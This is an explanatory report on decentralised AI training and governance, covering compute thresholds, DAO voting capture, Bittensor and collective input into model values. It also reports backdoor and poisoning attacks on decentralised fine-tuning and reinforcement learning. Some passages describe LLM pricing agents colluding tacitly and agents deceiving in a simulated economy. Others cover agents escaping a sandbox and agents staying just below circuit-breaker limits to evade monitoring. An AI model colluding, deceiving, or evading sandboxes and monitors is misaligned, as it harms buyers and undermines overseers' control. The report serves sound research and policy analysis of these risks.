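The trained model is still an ordinary 80-layer transformer. Its training history doesn't explain its outputs any more than its published weights do, but researchers can apply interpretability methods to the weights.

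In Pluralis's approach, no participant ever holds the complete weights. Avraham and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model's value then stays with the network that trained it. They hope eventually to make it impossible to extract the weights from a node. Someone who wanted to look for features inside such a model, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, would need the cooperation of participants at every stage. For the 2026 run, Pluralis itself may have been able to assemble the complete model from its stored checkpoints, if they covered all seven stages.

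### Faulty and dishonest contributors

Training can cope with machines that break down or drop out. In Pluralis's tests on models of about a billion parameters, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging, and it recovered fully once the system removed the failing machines.

Cheating is harder to deal with. A participant paid for each update could send random numbers or copy someone else's work. Covenant used a validator that applied some of the updates to the model and measured whether its predictions improved. Each participant also had assigned data, and an update that improved predictions more on other data than on the participant's assigned data received a negative score, since this suggested copying. The system also rescaled updates so that nobody could dominate the average by sending very large numbers.

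On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 16.9. The system accepted at most 20 and kept participants in reserve, so the difference doesn't measure dishonesty.

These checks measure whether an update improves the model on ordinary text, so they can miss a **backdoor**, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Suppose twelve credit unions train a loan model together, and one of them teaches it to refuse any applicant whose form contains a particular phrase. The model works well on every other form, so its average error looks normal.

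*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this kind of attack. In the experiments, organisations fine-tuned a model by exchanging small add-on sets of weights with their neighbours in a network. A single attacker could make the neighbours' models refuse prompts that contained a trigger, although the neighbours' own training data contained no poisoned examples. The attack worked on 48–63% of attempts. With a defence called CHORUS, in which each node checks its neighbours' weights before merging them, the rate fell to at most 2.2%. The experiments covered only two models and did not test attackers who were trying to get round CHORUS.

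The reinforcement learning stage of training can also be spread across many owners' machines. Nodes write answers to problems, and the model learns from the answers that score well. Because nodes exchange text rather than gradients, the work suits slow connections. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 nodes to generate text for its INTELLECT-2 model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that malicious nodes could add poisoned answers to the shared pool on maths and coding tasks, with success rates of up to 100% after as few as 50 rounds. The paper also tested two defences: one checks how probable each answer is under the model that supposedly wrote it, and the other uses a language model to judge the answers. Between them, the defences stopped every attack except one that fed the model correct but needlessly long answers.

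Splitting a model into stages doesn't remove the danger of attack. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack by a participant who holds one middle stage and has no direct access to the text. Using a larger model and dataset may not help much either, because the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays almost constant, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). A few well-chosen poisoned examples may therefore work even when most participants are honest.

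A closed developer also faces poisoned data, because it trains on web text that strangers wrote. But it doesn't have to accept model updates from people it cannot identify.

### Can governments still find large runs?

Several laws use the amount of computation in a training run as a rough sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 requires reporting from developers who exceed 10²⁶. Such rules are easier to enforce when training happens in large data centres, because inspectors can spot them by their power use and in satellite images.

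*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways low-communication training could weaken government oversight. One developer could secretly divide a run among many small sites, or a community could train a model with no central coordinator, which would leave a government with nobody to hold responsible.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated secret distributed training by a developer with plenty of money, home-grade internet connections, and sites small enough to escape even the strictest proposed registration rule. The developer could exceed both the EU and the Californian compute thresholds, but costs rose steeply at the higher one as efficiency fell. Rahman estimates that, adjusted for quality, the run that reached 10²⁶ operations would produce a model no better than one from a centralised run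 with about a fifth as many. These results are extrapolated from much smaller experiments, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such a run.

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, so the institute has reason both to look for loopholes and to show that it can close them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed. MIRI estimates that evasion would then cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. Each extra site needs chips that someone might trace and technicians who might report it. MIRI also proposes rewards for whistleblowers and a right to inspect suspicious places.

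Open community runs pose a different problem, since they advertise for participants and are easy to find. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computing that would trigger the EU's evaluations, so size alone would not have brought it under those rules. If a company organised a later run that exceeded that threshold, officials could approach the company. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised, although several developers were aiming for that.

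### Does AGI need a giant data centre?

Goertzel thinks the first AGI may not need the kind of installation that governments can monitor, in which case they could not enforce a pause. He says Hyperon can run on networks of ordinary computers or modest server farms. Part of his reason is technical. Today's neural networks learn by backpropagation, which sends an error signal back through every layer. He prefers methods such as predictive coding, in which each part of a network learns mostly from its neighbours and so needs less long-distance communication. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) makes the related argument that networks of small participants could train capable models if developers can break training into local tasks that consumer machines can handle.

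Covenant-72B gives Goertzel some support by showing that strangers can train a fairly large model together over slow connections. Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs have also grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible.

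Covenant and Pluralis both trained transformers with backpropagation, so their success is not evidence about whether predictive coding or Hyperon can be trained this way. Goertzel has not published a comparable training run. Low-communication methods let developers use chips in different places, but do not reduce the number of chips they need. Large companies can also adopt these methods, as Kryś and colleagues point out. OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres.

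A decentralised network would have enough chips to draw on, since even the largest data centre in Epoch AI's 2025 count held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. Persuading owners to lend them would be harder. Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the number used to train GPT-4, in 100 days. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could have managed a frontier training run by 2025 standards, but Bitcoin pays its participants well. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

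It does expect them to stay fairly close behind as chips and algorithms improve. Goertzel's claim is therefore more plausible for later AGIs than for the first. A company might need a giant data centre to build the first AGI, and a network of smaller owners might train a similar one some years later.

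## How participants' values would guide the system

A community that trained a capable model together would still have to decide how the model should behave. Goertzel argues that a network's objective blends what its participants want, which puts it closer to the general welfare than a company that works for its shareholders. One can write such a blend as a weighted sum:

$$W = \sum_i w_i\,u_i$$

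Here *uᵢ* measures how much participant *i* values an outcome, and *wᵢ* is the weight the network gives that participant. The weights largely determine whose values guide the system. A shareholders' meeting also combines its participants' aims, weighting each person's by the shares they hold. A network that gives each token one vote uses the same formula, so someone with no tokens has a weight of zero.

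For a blend of participants' values to guide an AGI, the network has to decide who counts as a participant, find out what those people value, combine their answers, and make the system act on the result.

### Who takes part, and what they are asked

Lui and colleagues' formal model of decentralised AI has three kinds of participants. Miners supply data or computing, validators check the miners' work, and delegators put stake behind either group. A governance function decides upgrades, task allocation and disputes. People who only use the system or are affected by it have no place in the model unless they also take on one of these roles, so the refused loan applicant's interests would affect decisions only if someone with a vote cared about them.

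Singh and colleagues suggest including more people by having data owners form groups modelled on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which token holders vote on proposals and smart contracts typically carry out the results. Such a group could vote on which data to acquire and how to train and deploy a model. Patients whose records trained a medical model would then have a say, but later patients, who contributed no records, might not.

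A vote also records only people's answers to the question on the ballot. "Should the model refuse applicants with irregular incomes?" may get a different result from "Should the model ask about savings before it refuses anyone?" *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) found that votes in DAOs were associated with the choice of the proposal's author, the stance of each option and its position on the ballot. Whoever drafts the ballot may therefore have more influence than their tokens give them, although an association doesn't prove that the order of the options changed anyone's mind.

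Token holders also have a financial interest in the result. A holder who thinks reckless lending will bring in fees and raise the token's price may vote for it even while believing it is unfair. The network would record that vote as a preference for reckless lending.

### Four ways to count votes

Suppose a network has a million tokens. One investor holds 400,000, and 6,000 other people hold 100 each. The investor would have one vote in 6,001 if each person had one vote, but 40% of the votes if they were weighted by tokens.

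Quadratic voting is a compromise that lets people express how strongly they feel but requires more credits for each extra vote. Casting *v* votes requires *v*² credits, so 100 credits allow ten votes and 400 allow only 20. If tokens serve as credits, the investor gets about 632 votes and the others get ten each, or 60,000 in total, which reduces the investor's share to about 1%.

That works only if the investor votes under one identity. A person who spends 100 credits as one voter gets ten votes, but if the same person poses as a hundred voters with one credit each, they get a hundred votes. Here is what happens if the investor spreads 400,000 tokens over 400,000 wallets, and everyone votes:

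| Rule | Investor's share with one wallet | Share with 400,000 wallets |
|---|---:|---:|
| One vote per wallet | 0.02% | 98.5% |
| One vote per token | 40% | 40% |
| Quadratic | 1% | 87% |

Under token voting, an investor gains nothing by splitting tokens across several accounts, so the rule appeals to networks that don't know who their members are. The two rules that do most to limit the influence of wealth both require the network to tell people apart, so they depend on identity systems and share their weaknesses. Few existing organisations have tried to tell voters apart. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 large DAOs and found only two that verified voters' identities. In one of them, Goldfinch, 0.43% of the tokens were registered to vote.

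Reputation weighting sets how much a participant's vote counts according to their past conduct. A new wallet starts with little or no reputation, so creating thousands of them brings no immediate benefit. A patient attacker could still build good records for many identities. The network also needs someone to judge conduct.

Reputation also doesn't measure what the vote is about. If a node has computed loan scores correctly for two years, its reputation for reliability is a good reason to trust its next computation. But its owner may know no more than anyone else about what makes a loan policy fair.

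### Capture at low turnout

The table assumes that everyone votes, which is far from true in practice. If only 30% of the other holders' tokens take part, they cast 180,000 votes to the investor's 400,000. The investor then casts 69% of the votes with 40% of the tokens. More generally, a holder with a share *s* of the tokens, who always votes, casts this share of the votes when a proportion *p* of the other tokens take part:

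$$\frac{s}{s+p(1-s)}$$

A holder with a share *s* of the tokens has a majority of the votes cast once *s* exceeds *p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the turnout among the other tokens. If that turnout is 30%, the holder needs about 23% of the tokens, falling to about 9% if turnout is 10%.

Low turnout is common. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, 36 require holders to register before they can vote, and on average only 21% of eligible tokens were registered. If the holders of 21% of all other tokens voted, someone with about 17% of the supply could decide every vote alone. Some holders are apathetic, but others can't vote in practice. Many keep their tokens on exchanges or lend them out, and the exchange or lending program typically doesn't pass on the vote.

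Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, someone bought enough tokens on the open market to gain voting rights immediately and empty the treasury.

The usual defence is to make voters lock up their tokens, so that an attacker cannot sell before the damage lowers the price. None of the DAOs in the sample that required this had suffered such an attack. But the lock can last up to four years, and many holders who don't want to wait hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. As a result, one intermediary, Convex, now has a 53% majority of the voting power in the trading platform Curve, and others have majorities of 57% and 65% in two more DAOs.

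Delegation, in which a token holder lends votes to someone better informed, can also concentrate voting power. In the DAO Gitcoin, the ten largest delegates' share of voting power was 19.5 percentage points higher than the ten largest direct voters' share. Pahari and colleagues recommend letting one wallet divide its votes among many delegates, which would also let an exchange return votes to its customers.

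### When majorities go round in circles

Participants' values may not produce a single answer, even with equal votes and full turnout. Suppose a lending network has equal numbers of applicants, depositors and shareholders, who must choose whether to lend widely at low rates, lend cautiously at low rates, or charge high rates to cover the risk.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
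|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Lend widely | Lend cautiously | High rates |
| Depositors | Lend cautiously | High rates | Lend widely |
| Shareholders | High rates | Lend widely | Lend cautiously |

Applicants and shareholders prefer wide lending to cautious lending, so wide lending wins by two groups to one. Cautious lending beats high rates by the same margin, and high rates beat wide lending. Whatever policy the network adopts, two-thirds of its members would prefer a particular alternative.

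The person who sets the agenda can exploit this without buying tokens or faking identities. If the network first votes between wide and cautious lending and then votes between the winner and high rates, high rates win. Either of the other two options would win if it entered last instead.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The group must prefer *x* to *y* whenever everyone does, its ranking of *x* and *y* must depend only on how individuals rank those two, and no single person can always get their way.

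Groups can still make reasonable decisions despite Arrow's theorem. Cycles don't always arise, and they cannot if the options lie along one scale and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the only question were how much to lend, for example, majority voting would settle on the amount the middle voter prefers. A network can also let different groups decide different matters. *A Longitudinal Analysis of DAO Decentralization* describes "subDAOs", semi-autonomous units that some DAOs use because it is hard to have the whole community vote on every change.

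The network could also collect scores, which carry more information than rankings. Say applicants give wide lending 10 points, cautious lending 6 and high rates 0. Depositors give cautious lending 10, high rates 7 and wide lending 0, while shareholders give high rates 10, wide lending 3 and cautious lending 0. High rates win with 17 points, against 16 for cautious lending and 13 for wide lending. But if the applicants exaggerated and gave cautious lending 10, it would win with 20. The network also has to assume that one group's 10 means the same as another's.

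"A blend of its participants" could mean several different policies, and someone has to choose the rule for selecting one. The choice of rule can favour one group as much as the distribution of tokens does.

### Who holds the votes now

Most of the evidence on voting power comes from DAOs that run financial software, because few AI networks hold votes. In 39 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest token holders had more than half the voting power. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions.

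Other researchers use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one holder has everything. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found coefficients above 0.94 for voting power in all five large DAOs it analysed. Voters can extend their reach further by holding tokens in several DAOs. *Concentration in governance control across decentralized finance protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) traced shared holdings between protocols and identified influential addresses that link them.

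These figures count wallets, not people. They can overstate concentration when an exchange's wallet holds thousands of customers' tokens, and understate it when one person has many wallets. Still, concentrated holdings have visibly affected some decisions. The prediction market Polymarket sends disputes about whether an event happened to holders of a token called UMA. Weiss (2026) recounts in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* that the Wall Street Journal found a small group of large holders often decided these disputes.

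#### Bittensor

Bittensor is closer to what advocates of decentralised AI have in mind, and in 2025 it was the most valuable such project. It consists of "subnets", each a market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts or translating. The subnet's creator sets the task and the scoring rules. Miners do the work, validators score it, and the network uses the median score, weighted by stake, as the benchmark. A validator with more than half the stake therefore sets the benchmark alone. Validators earn more when their scores are close to the benchmark, so smaller validators have a reason to follow larger ones.

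In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed all 64 subnets using records up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, which gives some hope that power spreads as a network grows.

The study also shows how reputation can follow wealth. A validator's trust score on Bittensor measures agreement with the stake-weighted median, and in most subnets it was moderately correlated with the validator's own stake (roughly 0.45–0.65). Miners' pay was only weakly correlated with their trust scores (0.10–0.30) but much more strongly with their stake (0.50–0.80). Lui and Sun, who both work at another decentralised AI project, FLock.io, propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th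 percentile. A large holder could get round such a cap by using more wallets.

Bittensor changed its rules the day after their data ends. New tokens now go to subnets according to how much of Bittensor's token, TAO, people stake on each, so staking works as a continuous vote on which AI services to fund. Gaspar, in *State of Bittensor*, estimates that about 20% of the TAO in circulation is used this way. At that level, slightly more than 10% of the circulating supply would be a majority of the active stake. Gaspar owns a company that sells data about the subnets and says he will benefit if interest in them grows.

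Staking does not decide changes to the underlying software. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, there is no on-chain voting today, and a group called the Triumvirate makes privileged changes with three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, describes a replacement, not yet in operation, in which other bodies would review the Triumvirate's proposals. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* cites a co-founder's target of full decentralisation by around December 2027. Until then, the network, which has tens of thousands of miners, relies on the foundation's keyholders to respect participants' wishes.

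### The dispute over Ocean's tokens

The Superintelligence Alliance has also had a dispute about what a community's tokens are for. When the Alliance formed, its member projects merged their tokens, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that each project would keep its own leadership and token treasury.

After Ocean Protocol left in October 2025, the dispute shifted from the price of the shared token to the treasury of OceanDAO, an organisation meant to serve Ocean's community. Bubblemaps, a blockchain analysis company, reported that Ocean had converted 661 million of its own tokens into about 286 million of Fetch.ai's. According to Unchained, Bubblemaps traced nearly 270 million of those, worth about $120 million, to the exchange Binance or to a private dealer by 14 October. Humayun Sheikh, the head of Fetch.ai, accused Ocean of unauthorised transfers.

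Fetch.ai and three token holders filed a class action in New York in November. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures*, the plaintiffs' central allegation is that Ocean and its founders misled people about OceanDAO's autonomy and sold tokens they had promised to keep for community rewards. Ocean called Sheikh's claims false and libellous. According to the news site Yellow, it also argued that neither OceanDAO nor the company that manages its treasury had signed the merger agreement. Forkast reported that Ocean said it left because Fetch.ai had pressured it over converting tokens.

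Outsiders could use the ledger to count the tokens and trace them within days. But the ledger couldn't show whether anyone had the right to sell them, because that depended on promises and contracts made elsewhere. Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* records that in February 2026 Ocean's co-founders challenged the court's authority over defendants in Romania and Germany, and over the decentralised organisation. If courts accept such arguments, members of a network may struggle to hold anyone to account for its treasury.

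### Goertzel's safeguards

Goertzel calls governance capture "a live, unsolved engineering problem" and says his team has no fully proven solution yet. Besides reputation weighting and constitutional limits, he wants ASI:Chain to spread participation widely.

Wider participation would make capture harder. If turnout among the other holders rose from 30% to 80%, the investor with 40% of the tokens would cast 45% of the votes instead of 69%, and would need allies to win a majority. Reputation weighting could reduce the investor's power further, provided that reputation doesn't depend on wealth, as it partly does on Bittensor.

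Constitutional limits are the most promising of the three for people outside the network. A rule that no vote may let the loan model consider an applicant's race would protect applicants who have no tokens. However, token holders in a DAO can typically amend its governance rules, so a majority could remove the protection. Goertzel's constitution would have to be harder to change than those rules. The harder it is to change, the more the system's values come from whoever wrote the constitution rather than from a blend of its current participants. That may well be worthwhile, but the drafters would need scrutiny too.

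### Models trained on public input

The last step is for developers to apply the decision, because a vote that the loan model should treat market traders fairly does not itself change the model's weights. They can put the decision into the model's instructions, use it to choose between finished models, or train a model to follow it.

Developers often ask many people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce answers that score well on those preferences. In 2023 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that pooling such comparisons in the standard way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. In the lending example, each policy would get two points from one group, one from another and none from the third, so all three would tie.

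In 2023 Anthropic, a centralised developer, ran the clearest test of public input with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform for proposing and voting on short statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support across opinion groups, and reworded them as principles.

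They then trained one model on these principles and another on a set that Anthropic had written. In this training, an AI system compares possible answers against the written principles, and its judgements are used to train the model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, reports that the two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age and disability, and did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it more often reframed the question positively than refused to answer.

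So a single company can take values from people who own no part of it and train a model that behaves measurably differently. The participants also resembled the American public more closely than token holders are likely to, since the organisers recruited them by age, sex, income and region and counted each person once. But they were all American, and Anthropic's researchers decided which statements to merge and how to word the principles. The company was free to ignore the result. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights.

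OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, compared their answers with its written specification, and changed parts of the document. OpenAI chose which of the suggested changes to adopt.

Decentralised projects have achieved less. The best-known example is Botto, an image-generating "AI artist" that a DAO manages. The DAO's members vote on Botto's images, and their votes influence what it makes next. Weiss reports that its art has sold for millions of dollars, so token holders can clearly steer a model. But only about two-fifths of eligible tokens were registered to vote in Pahari and colleagues' data, and choosing attractive pictures is much easier than agreeing on rules for an AGI.

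Developers therefore do not need decentralisation to collect the public's values or train a model on them. Its possible advantage is that participants could make their decision binding, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could each decide how much of the public's advice to take. For the decision to be binding, a network would need voting rules that stop a few large token holders from controlling the result, and no small group could hold keys that override the vote. A company could also bind itself by contract to act on the results of a public process, or a legislature could require it to do so, and either arrangement could include people who own no tokens.

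## Market rules and sanctions for populations of agents

Even if a network's members agreed on common values, each owner would give its own agent a particular job. Agents that do their jobs faithfully can harm people they don't work for, even in a market with only two sellers.

### How two faithful agents can harm their customers

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and each tells its agent to maximise the firm's profit. If the agents put Q units on sale between them, the market price is

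$$P = 100 - Q$$

If the first agent sells q₁ units and its rival sells q₂, the first agent earns (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, which is highest at q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2. The rival faces the same problem, so when they compete, each sells 30 units. The price is then 40 and each agent earns 900. If each sells only 22.5 units, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.5.

This reduces buyers' consumer surplus, the gap between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, from 1,800 to 1,012.5. Buyers lose 787.5, while the two firms gain only 225 between them. Nobody gets the other 562.5, because the firms no longer make 15 units that buyers valued at far more than the 10 each costs to make. Each agent has done what its owner wanted, so it is aligned with its owner but not with the buyers.

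Either agent could do better for one round by cheating. If it sold 33.75 units while its rival kept to 22.5, it would earn about 1,139, or 127 more than by colluding. But if the rival then competed in every later round, the cheat would earn 112.5 less in each of them than by colluding. Collusion is therefore the better choice for an agent that values next round's profit at more than about 53% of this round's. The agents need no messages to keep colluding, because each can see what the other sold.

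### What language models do in such markets

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated an experiment in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. Prices still ended above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues then reset some runs and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war. The agent set a higher price than before, which suggests that this reasoning helped cause the high prices.

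The wording of the instructions strongly affected prices. One version told the agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other reminded them that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price under both, but much more under the profitability wording. In Garra's runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, 21 for each version, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profitability wording and 29% with the reminder. The average price with the reminder was slightly below the competitive level. An owner could therefore push its agent towards collusion with an instruction that sounds like ordinary business advice.

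Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers instead, telling some agents to maximise long-run profit ("patient") and others to maximise immediate profit ("short-sighted"). The table shows how far average prices ended above or below the competitive level.

| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
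| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, but one cannot see the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both patient and told to avoid colluding | not tested | −29% |

More sellers eventually made collusion harder. With the DeepSeek model, three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%, and the five never settled into collusion within 1,000 rounds. A language model paired with a Q-learning program, an older algorithm that learns by trial and error, didn't settle into collusion either. But a 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 14-billion-parameter one raised prices by 21%, almost as much as two identical models. The larger model held a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it, without any agreement between them.

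These results suggest that decentralisation could either lower or raise prices. A network that anyone can join may attract more sellers, and in the worked market five competing sellers would bring the price down to 25. That helps only if the sellers are independent, since one owner could register five agents and run them as one firm. A public ledger could also make collusion easier, because it would show every seller its rivals' past trades. When Keppo and colleagues withheld that information from one agent, the markup over the competitive price fell by 15 percentage points with both models. But outsiders need the same information to check the sellers, which is how transparency is supposed to make a decentralised network safer. The network could show trades only to auditors, or publish them after a delay, but someone would then have to control access.

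### DeepMind's four layers

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a market in which a patchwork AGI might emerge. The innermost is market design, the rules under which agents trade, including the identities, stakes and tamper-evident logs that other ledger proposals use. Under baseline agent safety, an agent may trade only if it resists manipulation by other agents, works inside its own restricted environment, and lets authorised people stop it. Inspectors would certify this and repeat the tests as methods improve.

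Monitoring covers dangers that the rules miss. Automated tools monitor the market, independent human overseers can investigate and intervene, and testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. The outermost layer, regulation, assigns legal liability, sets standards, requires insurance and limits how much power any group of agents can gather.

On liability, Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm responsible as a single legal entity. Treating a group of agents the same way would avoid some of the difficulty of tracing a failure to one agent. But it would require a legal entity that a court can act against, and the dispute over OceanDAO's treasury shows that a decentralised organisation may contest whether one exists.

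No layer needs to be perfect as long as the layers fail for different reasons. But reputation scores, fines and investigations after an accident would all rely on the same identity registry and logs, so someone who corrupted those records could weaken three of the four layers at once.

### Sandboxes and taxes

A sandbox separates the agents' market from the open internet, the banking system and critical infrastructure. Agents get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person checks any payment, program or message before it takes effect outside.

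In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers attribute to automated trading programs, to explain why AI agents need market rules. A similar crash among agents could spread to the human economy. To limit the damage, agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

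A completely sealed sandbox would be useless, because the agents' work has value only if it reaches people. Every opening is also a possible escape route, which the DeepMind framework calls the leakage problem. Human reviewers may receive far more requests than they can read, or a capable system may manipulate them. The technical barrier can also fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

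*Virtual Agent Economies* argues that no single firm can close the boundary, because its openness depends on everyone's choices. A company that lets its agents deal directly with customers may win business from one that makes its agents wait for approval. The paper therefore predicts that an open agent economy will emerge by accident unless governments and companies coordinate to prevent it. A sandbox would also do nothing about inequality among its users. The paper cites preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for the people they represent.

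Some harm comes from actions that are individually cheap and legal. Suppose an agent gains 2 cents by sending a query that costs other agents 5 cents in delays. A tax of 5 cents stops it from sending the query. An agent that would gain 8 cents still sends it and pays the tax, which is the right result because the benefit exceeds the harm. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a database that many agents share. An agent pays a high fee to submit text that is 95% redundant with verified entries, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate, and a low fee to submit something new.

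The harm is hard to measure. A second report of the same fact may be clutter, or it may be independent confirmation, and an agent could reword a duplicate to lower its fee. In the two-seller market, the buyers' loss is 393.75 per seller. A tax of that size would outweigh the 112.5 that each seller gains from collusion, but to calculate it the authority would have to know that competing firms would have sold 60 units.

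Garra tested a similar charge in simulation. After each round, a program set a probability of detection based on how far prices exceeded the competitive level, multiplied it by the seller's accumulated overcharges, and subtracted the result from the profit the agent saw. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the charge lowered the average under the profitability wording from 0.57 to 0.08. A written warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered it only to 0.24.

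The agents never learned the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed a regulator. They seem to have responded only to lower profits. Adding a third seller, whose prices varied at random around the old competitive level, worked even better, bringing the index to −0.37 against the benchmark for the larger market. But each condition had only seven runs, and the simulated regulator knew the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

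### Circuit breakers and early warnings

A circuit breaker slows or stops trading when a measurement crosses a limit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest triggers such as a rapid rise in the number of transactions, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The first response would be higher charges or a cap on how often particular agents can act. In the worst case, the circuit breaker would pause all non-essential activity until investigators had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

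Agents that know a limit can stay just below it. If 1,000 transactions a minute trigger a halt, a group can make 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some limits to change over time and remain secret. Limits are hard to keep secret in an ordinary smart contract, because every node runs the contract's code, where the limit is visible. Secret limits therefore need a trusted party to hold them, which a decentralised network is supposed to avoid.

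A circuit breaker designed for sudden shocks would also miss a lot of gradual harm. Two sellers that charge 55 every round cause no spike in transactions and no volatility, so their market would look unusually calm.

Detecting a patchwork AGI is harder because nobody knows exactly what to measure. The DeepMind proposal is to map which agents work together and look for a stable, closely connected group that might be turning into an "intelligence core". Overseers would become more concerned if the group suddenly got better at difficult tasks while gathering resources. They could then quarantine its members, ration their computing power, or disable tools that let agents modify themselves.

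The map can flag harmless groups and miss dangerous ones. A well-run accounting department of twenty agents would also look like a stable, closely connected group. A dangerous group might be hard to see because agents can copy themselves, create assistants, or disappear and return under other identities. If the group's ability grows gradually, it may never produce a jump. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of growth as well, but someone would still have to decide what rate justifies shutting down a productive business.

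### The governance graph

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing agents with a public rulebook that software enforces. Following Crawford and Ostrom's work on human institutions, they distinguish norms, which specify who must or must not do something and when, from rules, which add a penalty for breaking the norm. "Sellers must not divide the market" is a norm, and adding "or they lose 35% of the round's profit" makes it a rule. People often follow norms out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but Pierucci and colleagues think AI agents may lack any reliable equivalent, so their proposal relies entirely on penalties.

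Reputation can fail to prevent deception even when agents have one to protect. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, cites a simulated economy called La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of agents behaved deceptively during crises although nobody had rewarded them for it. The deceptive agents gained wealth much faster than honest ones. This evidence is weak because it comes from one simulation and Ruan cites it to support a system that Ruan's organisation is building.

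The rulebook is a governance graph. Its nodes are the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and its links are the permitted changes from one status to another. A published file, the manifest, lists every status, every permitted change and the evidence that triggers it. A program called the Oracle compares agents' public conduct with the manifest. A second program, the Controller, applies a penalty only if the manifest allows that change of status, and records it in a log.

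Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, built a version for markets with two sellers and two products. The Oracle checked for sellers that changed their output in step, kept their quantities too similar for too long, specialised in one product, or held too large a share of that product's sales. A fined seller lost 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, depending on its record, and at least $200. Persistent offenders could face suspension, during which they produced nothing.

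Sellers could also recover their standing. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a fined seller that behaved better for two rounds earned a credit it could use to lower its fine. It got no reduction while the market remained too concentrated. The designers wanted sellers to gain more from returning to good conduct than from hiding bad conduct.

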